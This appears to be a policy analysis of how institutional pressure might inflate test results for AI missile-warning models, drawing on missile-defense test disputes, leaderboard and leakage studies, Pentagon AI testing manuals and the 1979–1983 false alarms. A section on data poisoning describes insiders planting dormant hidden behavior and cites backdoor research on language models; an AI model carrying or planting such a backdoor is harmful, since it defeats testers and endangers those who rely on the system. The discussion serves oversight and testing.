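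A false alarm from the model wouldn't necessarily become a false warning to the president. Operators can compare satellite data with radar, and Medeiros described FORGE as a way to make that easier. But officers who expect one false alarm every ten days and get twice as many may start to distrust the model, even when its warning is correct.

### What civilian machine learning shows

Researchers have measured selective reporting and contaminated tests in civilian machine learning, where there are many more public results to check. Nobody has published comparable figures for real warning models.

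*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by having visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The paper analyzes about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. It shows that some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

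Choosing the highest of many scores exaggerates quality even when every score is measured honestly. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance varies their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will on average be about 20 points too high. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study and denied treating any developer unfairly.

The same study also measured how much developers could gain by training on Arena data. It compared a version of a model trained without Arena data to one trained on a mixture containing 70 percent Arena data. On a related test, the first version won 23.5 percent of its contests and the second won 49.9 percent. The experiment shows how much a model can gain from practicing on material that resembles its test, but it doesn't prove that human voters would have been equally impressed, because an automated judge scored the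 contests.

Leakage is a more basic fault, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reports of it from 17 scientific fields and counted 294 affected papers. The count includes only cases that somebody had already found, so it doesn't measure how common leakage is. Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined studies that predicted civil wars, in which complex machine-learning models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors. In one study, the researchers had filled gaps in the data using training and test examples together.

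An equally innocent mistake could affect a warning model. Suppose a satellite records each launch in 18 nearly identical images, and a developer randomly assigns 80 percent of all images to training and the rest to testing. The chance that all 18 images of a launch end up in training is 0.8¹⁸, or about 2 percent, so almost every launch will appear in both sets. The model can then score well on the test by recognizing launches it has already seen. Keeping all the images of a launch in the same set prevents this, but a reviewer who knows only the number of training and test images can't tell whether the developer did this.

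The civilian evidence makes it quite likely that competent people under ordinary pressure will sometimes produce inflated scores for warning models too. It doesn't show how inflated those scores would be, because ranking chatbots and predicting civil wars are very different from detecting a rocket plume, which has a well-understood physical cause.

### How internal distortion differs from data poisoning

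*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) includes insiders among the people who might poison data. An employee who secretly works for a foreign government could therefore poison a model. A manager who drops awkward recordings to pass a review would not be poisoning it, even if both deleted the same files, because the manager wants the model to look good, while the employee wants it to fail, perhaps only in circumstances an enemy has chosen.

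*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the Department of Defense's rules for testing AI, partly blurs the distinction between deliberate and accidental corruption. Its glossary calls data poisoning a type of attack, but the manual also tells testers to plan for "inadvertent or malicious data poisoning". This is sensible for testers, since both kinds harm the model, but an investigator still has to establish the motive.

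Changes made by program staff and changes made by an attacker usually leave different traces. Program staff have permission to change the data and little reason to hide routine decisions, so there may be emails, meeting notes and earlier versions of the files. Much of what is known about IFT-1A comes from the contractors' own reports. A competent attacker would try to leave no such records. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, warn that poisoned examples can bias a model while leaving "no obvious fingerprints in the final system". They cite research by the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant hidden behavior in language models of very different sizes. That result doesn't show how few altered images would corrupt an infrared detector.

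But some security measures work better against an attacker than against the program itself. Access logs can reveal an intruder, and a file's digital fingerprint can prove that nobody has changed the file since the program stored it, but neither will show that the program left out a third of the recordings beforehand. In July 2025, according to DOT&E, the Space Force tested the cyber defenses of the early-warning radar at Fylingdales in England, including against insider threats. Such a test is designed to catch people abusing their access, not an engineer using that access normally to clean up a data set.

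Testing should detect internal distortion more easily than poisoning by an attacker. A model trained without any launches through cloud will probably do badly on the first fair test that includes them. A poisoned model may behave normally until it receives a particular signal known only to the attacker, and even a hard test might never include that signal. Hershkovitz warns that such poisoning could lie dormant until a crisis.

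This advantage depends on someone running the fair test. If the program's own simulation supplies all the hard cases, internal distortion can also remain hidden until a real attack. An enemy that learned about the weakness could exploit it without poisoning any data.

### Four checks and the Pentagon's rules

The Pentagon issued its manuals on AI testing and simulation on December 9, 2024. The Department of War (an older name that the Department of Defense now also uses) still listed both without amendments in *DoW Issuances* in July 2026. Both manuals explicitly cover the missile defense system, and they apply to other weapons and sensors bought through the Pentagon's usual routes. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds advice on testing during development. Manuals set out requirements and guidebooks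 describe how to meet them, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center.

| Check | Faults it can catch | What the two manuals require |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed test set | Models, predictions or thresholds adjusted after the result | Testers must keep an independent set that developers never see |
| Analysis window fixed in advance | Selected data | Testers must set criteria for accepting a simulation at the start, but there is no explicit rule on which part of a recording counts |
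| Outside access to raw data | Selected data, faked outcomes, easier targets | Government testers must get the training data, with no explicit right to raw sensor data and none for outside reviewers |
| Target sets chosen by others | Missing hard cases, easier targets | Testers must take part in choosing the test data, but no separate body has to design the targets |

The rule on sealed test sets is the strongest. Developers and testers share the ordinary test set, but the independent set must have no examples in common with the developers' data, represent real operations, and include unfamiliar cases. A contractor could still truthfully advertise a high "test score" from the shared set, so readers need to know which set the score came from.

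However, the rule allows the independent set to consist entirely of synthetic data. Its examples must differ from the training examples, but the rule itself doesn't require them to come from a different simulation. If both sets came from the simulation that makes plumes too bright, the model would pass the sealed test as easily as the ordinary one.

The simulation manual partly closes this gap by forbidding anyone to validate a simulation with data used to create, fit or train it. That would stop the team in the invented program from checking its simulated plumes against the same clear-weather launches it had used to build them. But a simulation of a nuclear attack has to go beyond anything sensors have recorded. DOT&E's *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation* (2016) called it "extremely dangerous" to extend a simulation to significantly different conditions. The 2024 manual,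 which replaced that guidance, allows testers to extrapolate using well-established physics if they state the limits and estimate the uncertainty, though it adds that a lack of real data may sometimes rule out approval. The newer approach is probably the only practical one for nuclear warning, but it depends heavily on the quality of those uncertainty estimates.

Fixing the analysis window is the easiest of the four checks. Before seeing any results, the program would write down which recordings and seconds it will score and what would justify an exclusion. If TRW had done this, it could still have dropped the early seconds when the sensor was cooling, but it would have had to explain why it left out 7 usable seconds at the end. The AI manual requires test plans to describe the data and the measures of performance, and a strict tester could cite those provisions to demand a fixed window.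 The manual also allows developers to repeat training until a model reaches the required performance. That is normal practice, but it makes a complete record of the failed attempts more valuable.

The AI manual requires much more access than most reviewers of IFT-1A had. Program managers must give the test organizations the training data, information about its origin and the model's technical specifications. Test plans must state which data are real and which are synthetic. These requirements would help a reviewer find a labeling error or an overly bright simulation. They wouldn't necessarily reveal recordings that the program discarded before assembling the training data. GAO or a university would have to negotiate its own access.

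The hardest check to arrange is having others choose the targets. In 2010 JASON recommended that an independent agency design countermeasures, simulate their effects and, where warranted, build them and fly them in intercept tests. JASON had already seen a smaller version of this work. A team of outside scientists challenged the Missile Defense Agency's theory of discrimination, first without any inside knowledge, as an enemy working alone might, and then with full access, as an enemy with stolen secrets might. By JASON's account, this overturned some long-held assumptions in 2006.

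Under the AI manual, the test organizations choose the test data together with a "trusted agent" whom the program manager helps to appoint. They can gain some independence from the program by starting from existing defense planning scenarios, but those scenarios may be out of date. DOT&E has suggested that the Missile Defense Agency explore targets with adjustable properties, so that testers can quickly try many variations of a threat. Lockheed Martin describes using AI to generate test cases for its new interceptor. This could cover far more situations than engineers could write by hand, but a generator built on the developer's assumptions may omit the same situations the developer overlooked.

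Exceptions could weaken all of these rules. DOT&E, which has lost most of its staff, can approve departures from both manuals for programs on its oversight list, and it can let a program take official results from a simulation that no one has accredited yet. The armed services must still follow the manuals for programs that have left the list, including the early-warning radars, but neither manual gives DOT&E authority to decide on exceptions for those programs.

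The AI manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until the Pentagon has better ways to test them. Its rules would therefore cover a model trained on labeled examples to classify infrared scenes, but not a chatbot that summarized the same scenes for a warning officer.

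## Whether the precedent holds

The case for treating the missile-defense disputes as a precedent for warning models rests on four premises:

1. Program pressure shaped the evidence about missile defense.
2. The institutions that build and judge warning models are under similar pressure.
3. Real attacks are too rare to correct the data.
4. Existing reviews would not reliably catch the fault.

If all four are true, a warning model could be much worse than its test scores suggest, and possibly nobody would find out before an attack. The record supports a weaker version of this argument. It gives good reason to expect that a program will leave out hard cases and overstate its results, but little reason to expect that it will invent detections. Everyday launches would also expose some of the resulting errors, though probably not the ones that matter most in a nuclear war.

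### What the missile-defense cases can support

The plan to fake a hit is the least useful episode here, because officials meant it to deceive the Soviet Union and, as GAO found, dropped it before the successful 1984 flight. The undisclosed heating of the target is better evidence that a program's staff will make their own system look better than it is, though GAO accepted the technical reason for making the target easier to see.

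The dispute over IFT-1A also ended without a finding of misconduct. But Godfrey, who cleared the scientists on the POET team, wrote that omitting the sensor's faults might have been misconduct if the report had been a journal article. He judged the POET report differently partly because it was classified and had few readers. Evaluations of warning models will often be classified too, and their authors may likewise assume that their few readers already know about the faults.

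Honest omissions can damage a data set as much as dishonest ones, so a narrower version of the premise holds. Programs under pressure made their tests easier, selected data and described the results generously, but they also reported their misses.

TRW's engineers could change a prediction by hand, but nobody can change a trained model's predictions so directly. The adjusted reference data of 1997 are therefore a poor guide to how distortion would enter a warning model. The choice of which 17 seconds to analyze is a much better guide, because people can make that kind of choice before any software runs.

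### A fight over a new warning satellite

The best public evidence that program pressure affects warning systems comes from a 1993 dispute. *Strategic Satellite Systems in a Post-Cold War Environment* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1994), the record of a hearing that February, contains both sides.

The United States had used Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites to detect missile launches since 1971. The Air Force wanted to replace them with the Follow-On Early Warning System (FEWS), at a cost of $13 billion to $18 billion, but Congress told it to look at cheaper alternatives. Guido Aru, an engineer at the Aerospace Corporation, a research center that advises the Air Force, led a study of one alternative, upgrading DSP. According to the study, this would save about $10 billion through 2015.

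Major General Garry Schnelzer, who led the Air Force's review, left this upgrade out of the report to Congress because it did not meet the requirements. He included another version of DSP that cost about as much as FEWS, and concluded that FEWS was the cheapest option. According to Aru, that version didn't meet the requirements either. Aerospace's president then recalled Aru's written report after a call from General Charles Horner, the head of US Space Command, who strongly supported FEWS. Air Force investigators found that Horner had not ordered the recall.

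The performance estimates are the part of the dispute most relevant to warning models. Aru testified that officials had charged DSP about $1 billion for improvements to its sensor and ground processing but had left out the resulting gains in performance. They had also assumed that FEWS would exceed its specification, though its preliminary design review was still years away. Major Roger Hall, who worked in the program office, complained that "the answer chosen is usually the one which portrays FEWS to the best advantage".

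Colonel Edward Dietz, the former manager of DSP, objected to a claim that FEWS would operate in the presence of high clouds. A listener might think FEWS could see missiles through clouds, which neither it nor DSP could do except in very limited cases. Dietz worried that "everybody seems to know what the boss wants to know" and gives that answer.

An Air Force inquiry disagreed, concluding that the data were accurate and the process was sound. It found that the cost comparison had counted 13 satellites for one DSP option and 12 for FEWS, which overstated the DSP option's cost by about $600 million, but it treated this as an oversight. It also confirmed that the government had tried to discredit Aru's report, "but for logical reasons", mainly that only FEWS met the military's requirements.

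That defense is weaker than it sounds, because Air Force Space Command, which Horner also headed, had drafted the detailed requirements. A GAO official testified that nobody had validated them, and the Institute for Defense Analyses considered them unjustified. If a program's supporters write the requirements, they can determine the result of a comparison before anyone measures performance.

The critics had their own loyalties. Dietz had run the rival program, and Aru had worked for the company that made DSP's sensor, though he had left six years earlier. Thomas Quinn, a Pentagon official, told the subcommittee that two reviews had found no advantage in Aru's upgrade that outweighed the benefits of holding a competition for a new satellite. Even if Aru was wrong about which satellite to buy, the comparison could still have been slanted, as he claimed.

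The pressure also affected TRW, a contractor that was competing to build FEWS and had been promoting a different kind of sensor. TRW declined to give Pentagon analysts data on that sensor after Horner questioned its commitment to FEWS. The Air Force inquiry found that Horner had not told TRW to withhold the data, but that his remarks had influenced the company's decision. TRW later gave the data to a more senior official.

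Program pressure is the most likely explanation for much of this, though the Air Force denied that its data were misleading. The case is more than 30 years old and involved a purchase rather than the training of a model. Developers of warning software still compete for contracts and answer to officials with schedules to meet, but there is no public evidence that they have slanted their data. It is therefore plausible but unproven that similar pressure affects the data used in current warning models.

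### What everyday launches can correct

Warning sensors have a great advantage over interceptors because they observe real missiles all the time. In the dispute over FEWS, a general told Congress that DSP could locate a launcher only to within an area the size of Washington, D.C., while FEWS could narrow it down to a football stadium. Aru replied that DSP had already done much better than that with real launches during the 1991 Gulf War.

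They could do the same for a warning model. Suppose a program says its model detects 99 percent of dim launches, but the true rate is 60 percent. With ten dim launches a year, the chance of at least one miss is:

if the true rate is 60 percent: 1 − 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 99.4%

if the true rate is 99 percent: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

On average the model would miss four of the ten, so a year of use would probably expose the false claim. This only works if a radar or another source reports the launches the model missed and someone compares those reports with the model's.

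False alarms are easier to notice because people have to deal with them. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), counted 3,703 routine conferences among warning centers in 18 months. Most were about harmless things that sensors had detected, and others followed changes to the sensors. Officers held another 147 conferences about possible threats to North America. Under those conditions, officers would soon stop trusting a model that often mistook sunlight for a missile.

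But daily use provides no examples of a mass attack, or of radars working through the effects of nuclear explosions. With no such events, the calculation above gives no chance of finding the error, however bad the model is. The premise that real events are too rare therefore holds for a large nuclear attack but not for single launches.

### What reviewers caught and could not change

The fight over FEWS is also evidence that reviews can work. In 1991 GAO pointed out that five studies supported the idea of a cheaper, improved DSP. In 1993 the Institute for Defense Analyses called Aru's concept technically sound, and an outside group under Robert Everett found that FEWS had only a marginal advantage in locating launchers. The Pentagon canceled FEWS late that year, before anyone had built a satellite.

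Some of this depended on luck. A copy of Aru's report reached a Navy office in the Pentagon while the Air Force was trying to recover it. According to Aru, the Pentagon's acting inspector general had another copy seized so that at least one would survive. Aerospace's president refused to let Aru brief Everett's whole group, though one member later heard the case. The reviewers could also check claims about FEWS against the record of a satellite already in orbit, while someone reviewing a model's performance in a mass attack would have no such record.

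A fault can also go unfixed after it is found. In the 1970s the Pentagon made NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, use a standard type of computer. The computers had too little capacity, so NORAD had to postpone 49 of its missile-warning requirements, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). GAO had reported this in 1978 and recommended replacing the system. According to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), nobody took effective action, and the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979.

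The premise about reviews is therefore too absolute. Outsiders have found serious faults in warning programs, sometimes years in advance, but they couldn't always get anyone to act.

### The simulated attack of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, two months after the Air Force accepted the new system, NORAD's screens showed a huge Soviet missile attack. According to a U.S. Space Force account, technicians had planned to test new software by simulating World War III on an off-line backup system, but the simulation reached the live computers. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the simulated attack had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and missiles, as a good test would.

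Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to telephone President Jimmy Carter when he learned that the alarm was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) includes a memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to Carter how officers had recognized the mistake. The warning satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Officers at other command posts noticed the contradiction within a minute because they received some data directly from the sensors. Brown wrote that they had ruled out an attack in less than six minutes, but the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight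 minutes.

GAO blamed an operating error, saying someone had accidentally fed test data into the live system. But NORAD's commander wrote in a letter that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure after four months of work, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

Pressure on the program may have contributed indirectly to the alarm. The new system was years late, and NORAD had no separate place to test software until it set up a $16 million facility after the alarm. But GAO found no link between the alarm and the rules for buying computers, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone altered data to make the system look better.

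Two more false alarms followed in June 1980, and these had a technical cause. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. According to Hart and Goldwater, a faulty chip replaced some zeros with twos, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD then changed the format so that a line check no longer looked like an attack report. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony from several years later, also mentions lax test procedures and says false events had not stopped.

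These incidents show how a simulated attack can pass for a real one, though they don't support the argument about program pressure. A developer who collects old warning messages as training data would need to know which ones came from tests. If nobody has marked the test messages, the most realistic simulations will be the hardest to find.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's new Oko warning satellites reported an American missile launch. The screen displayed the word "LAUNCH", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022). The system then reported five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

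The immediate cause was technical, probably sun glint. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) note in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that both American and Russian warning satellites were supposed to have low false alarm rates. The designers evidently hadn't allowed for every condition the satellites would meet. A model would have the same kind of gap if its developers had removed the glint scenes from its data.

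Some accounts say that the Soviet military put Oko into service before it was ready. That would make program pressure a contributing cause, which is believable because governments on both sides fielded systems early. Establishing it would take Soviet test records showing which faults the testers knew about and who decided to go ahead anyway. Even proof that the system was rushed into service would not show that anyone distorted its test results, because the testers could have reported every fault honestly to commanders who accepted the risk.

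### Separate sensors and human judgment

The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 all ended without a launch, which suggests that an error in a warning model needn't be disastrous. The United States checks satellite data against radar. To show how much difference the second source can make, consider an invented example in which an enemy launches a small attack with missiles that are hard to detect. The satellites have an 80 percent chance of recognizing the attack and cause a false alarm every 5 days. The radars have a 95 percent chance of recognizing it and cause a false alarm every 100 days.

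| Rule for sounding the alarm | Chance of recognizing the attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites alone | 80% | One every 5 days |
| Both must agree | 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% | 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 a day, or one every 500 days |
| Either is enough | 1 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 99% | About one every 5 days |

Requiring satellites and radars to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but it slightly raises the chance of missing an attack. It also delays the warning, because radars detect an intercontinental missile several minutes after satellites do. That delay would matter more in a submarine attack, which could arrive much sooner.

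The table assumes that the satellites and radars make mistakes independently. In 1979 the other command posts could check NORAD's display against data they received directly from satellites and some radars. They could not check data from the remaining sensors, which went only to NORAD. The Space Force now plans to process satellite and radar data in the same ground system, which could make the data easier to compare. But if one model interprets both, or if developers train two models on the same flawed simulation, the same mistake could appear in both the satellite and radar results and be taken for confirmation.

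Not every country has two healthy warning systems to compare. A March 2025 post in *Early warning*, an archive on the specialist blog Russian strategic nuclear forces, reported that Russia seemed to have only three warning satellites left. A post from that December describes the satellite system as not in good shape.

People provide a further check, and Brown praised the American system for letting human judgment override computer mistakes. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the officers handled the false data well in June 1980, but they noticed confusion afterwards. They asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that came just after false data.

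Human judgment is also better at rejecting some errors than others. Petrov dismissed the 1983 alarm partly because five missiles made no sense as an American attack. If a flawed model detected only five missiles out of a hundred, the real attack would look as implausible as the false one did, and a sensible officer might dismiss it too. The radars might correct the count a few minutes later, if they detected the missiles clearly and their own software didn't have the same flaw.

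### A missed attack or a false alarm

Before a warning model enters service, program pressure can hide both missed launches and false alarms. A program can drop dim launches from its test data, which hides the misses, as easily as it can drop sun glint, which hides the false alarms. What it exaggerates most will probably depend on what it is selling. Supporters of FEWS emphasized how much more it would detect, as SciTec does with its AI software. If a developer makes a model more sensitive to support such a claim and tests it on clean data, the model will raise more false alarms than expected. Oko may have had this problem if it did enter service too early.

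Once the model is in use, the incentives change. Each false alarm wakes people up and damages the program's reputation, while a weakness in detecting a mass attack does no such damage until an attack comes. The program therefore has a strong reason to raise the threshold for an alarm.

The invented model described earlier detects 99 percent of easy launches and 60 percent of hard ones, and causes a false alarm every five days. Suppose its operators raise the threshold until it causes a false alarm only every 50 days, and it then detects 99 percent of easy launches but only 40 percent of hard ones. Suppose also that there are 190 easy launches and 10 hard ones each year.

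| Average result | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in a year | 73 | 7 |
| Ordinary launches missed in a year | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Missiles missed in an attack with 50 easy and 50 hard ones | 20.5 | 30.5 |

The model would now miss ten more missiles in an attack without the operators knowing it. They would see 66 fewer false alarms and only two more missed launches, which looks like an excellent trade.

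Warning commands have reasons to resist this drift. Missing an attack is the worst failure they can imagine, and Hart and Goldwater wrote that the system must be sensitive enough not to miss any launches. Their mission therefore pushes them toward false alarms. Still, the changes after June 1980 guarded against false alarms. Previously, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, had instructions to alert crews at any sign of an attack. The new instructions usually required the officer to first compare NORAD's warning with data coming directly from the sensors.

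Program pressure seems more likely to make a mature warning model prone to missing or undercounting an attack than prone to false alarms. This is an inference from the incentives, and no public data on warning models can confirm it. Raising the threshold may be the right decision, because a false alarm could start a nuclear war, while a model that detects about 70 of 100 missiles still gives warning. But commanders can't weigh that choice properly if the program has dropped the hard launches from its tests, because they won't know how many more missiles the higher threshold would miss.
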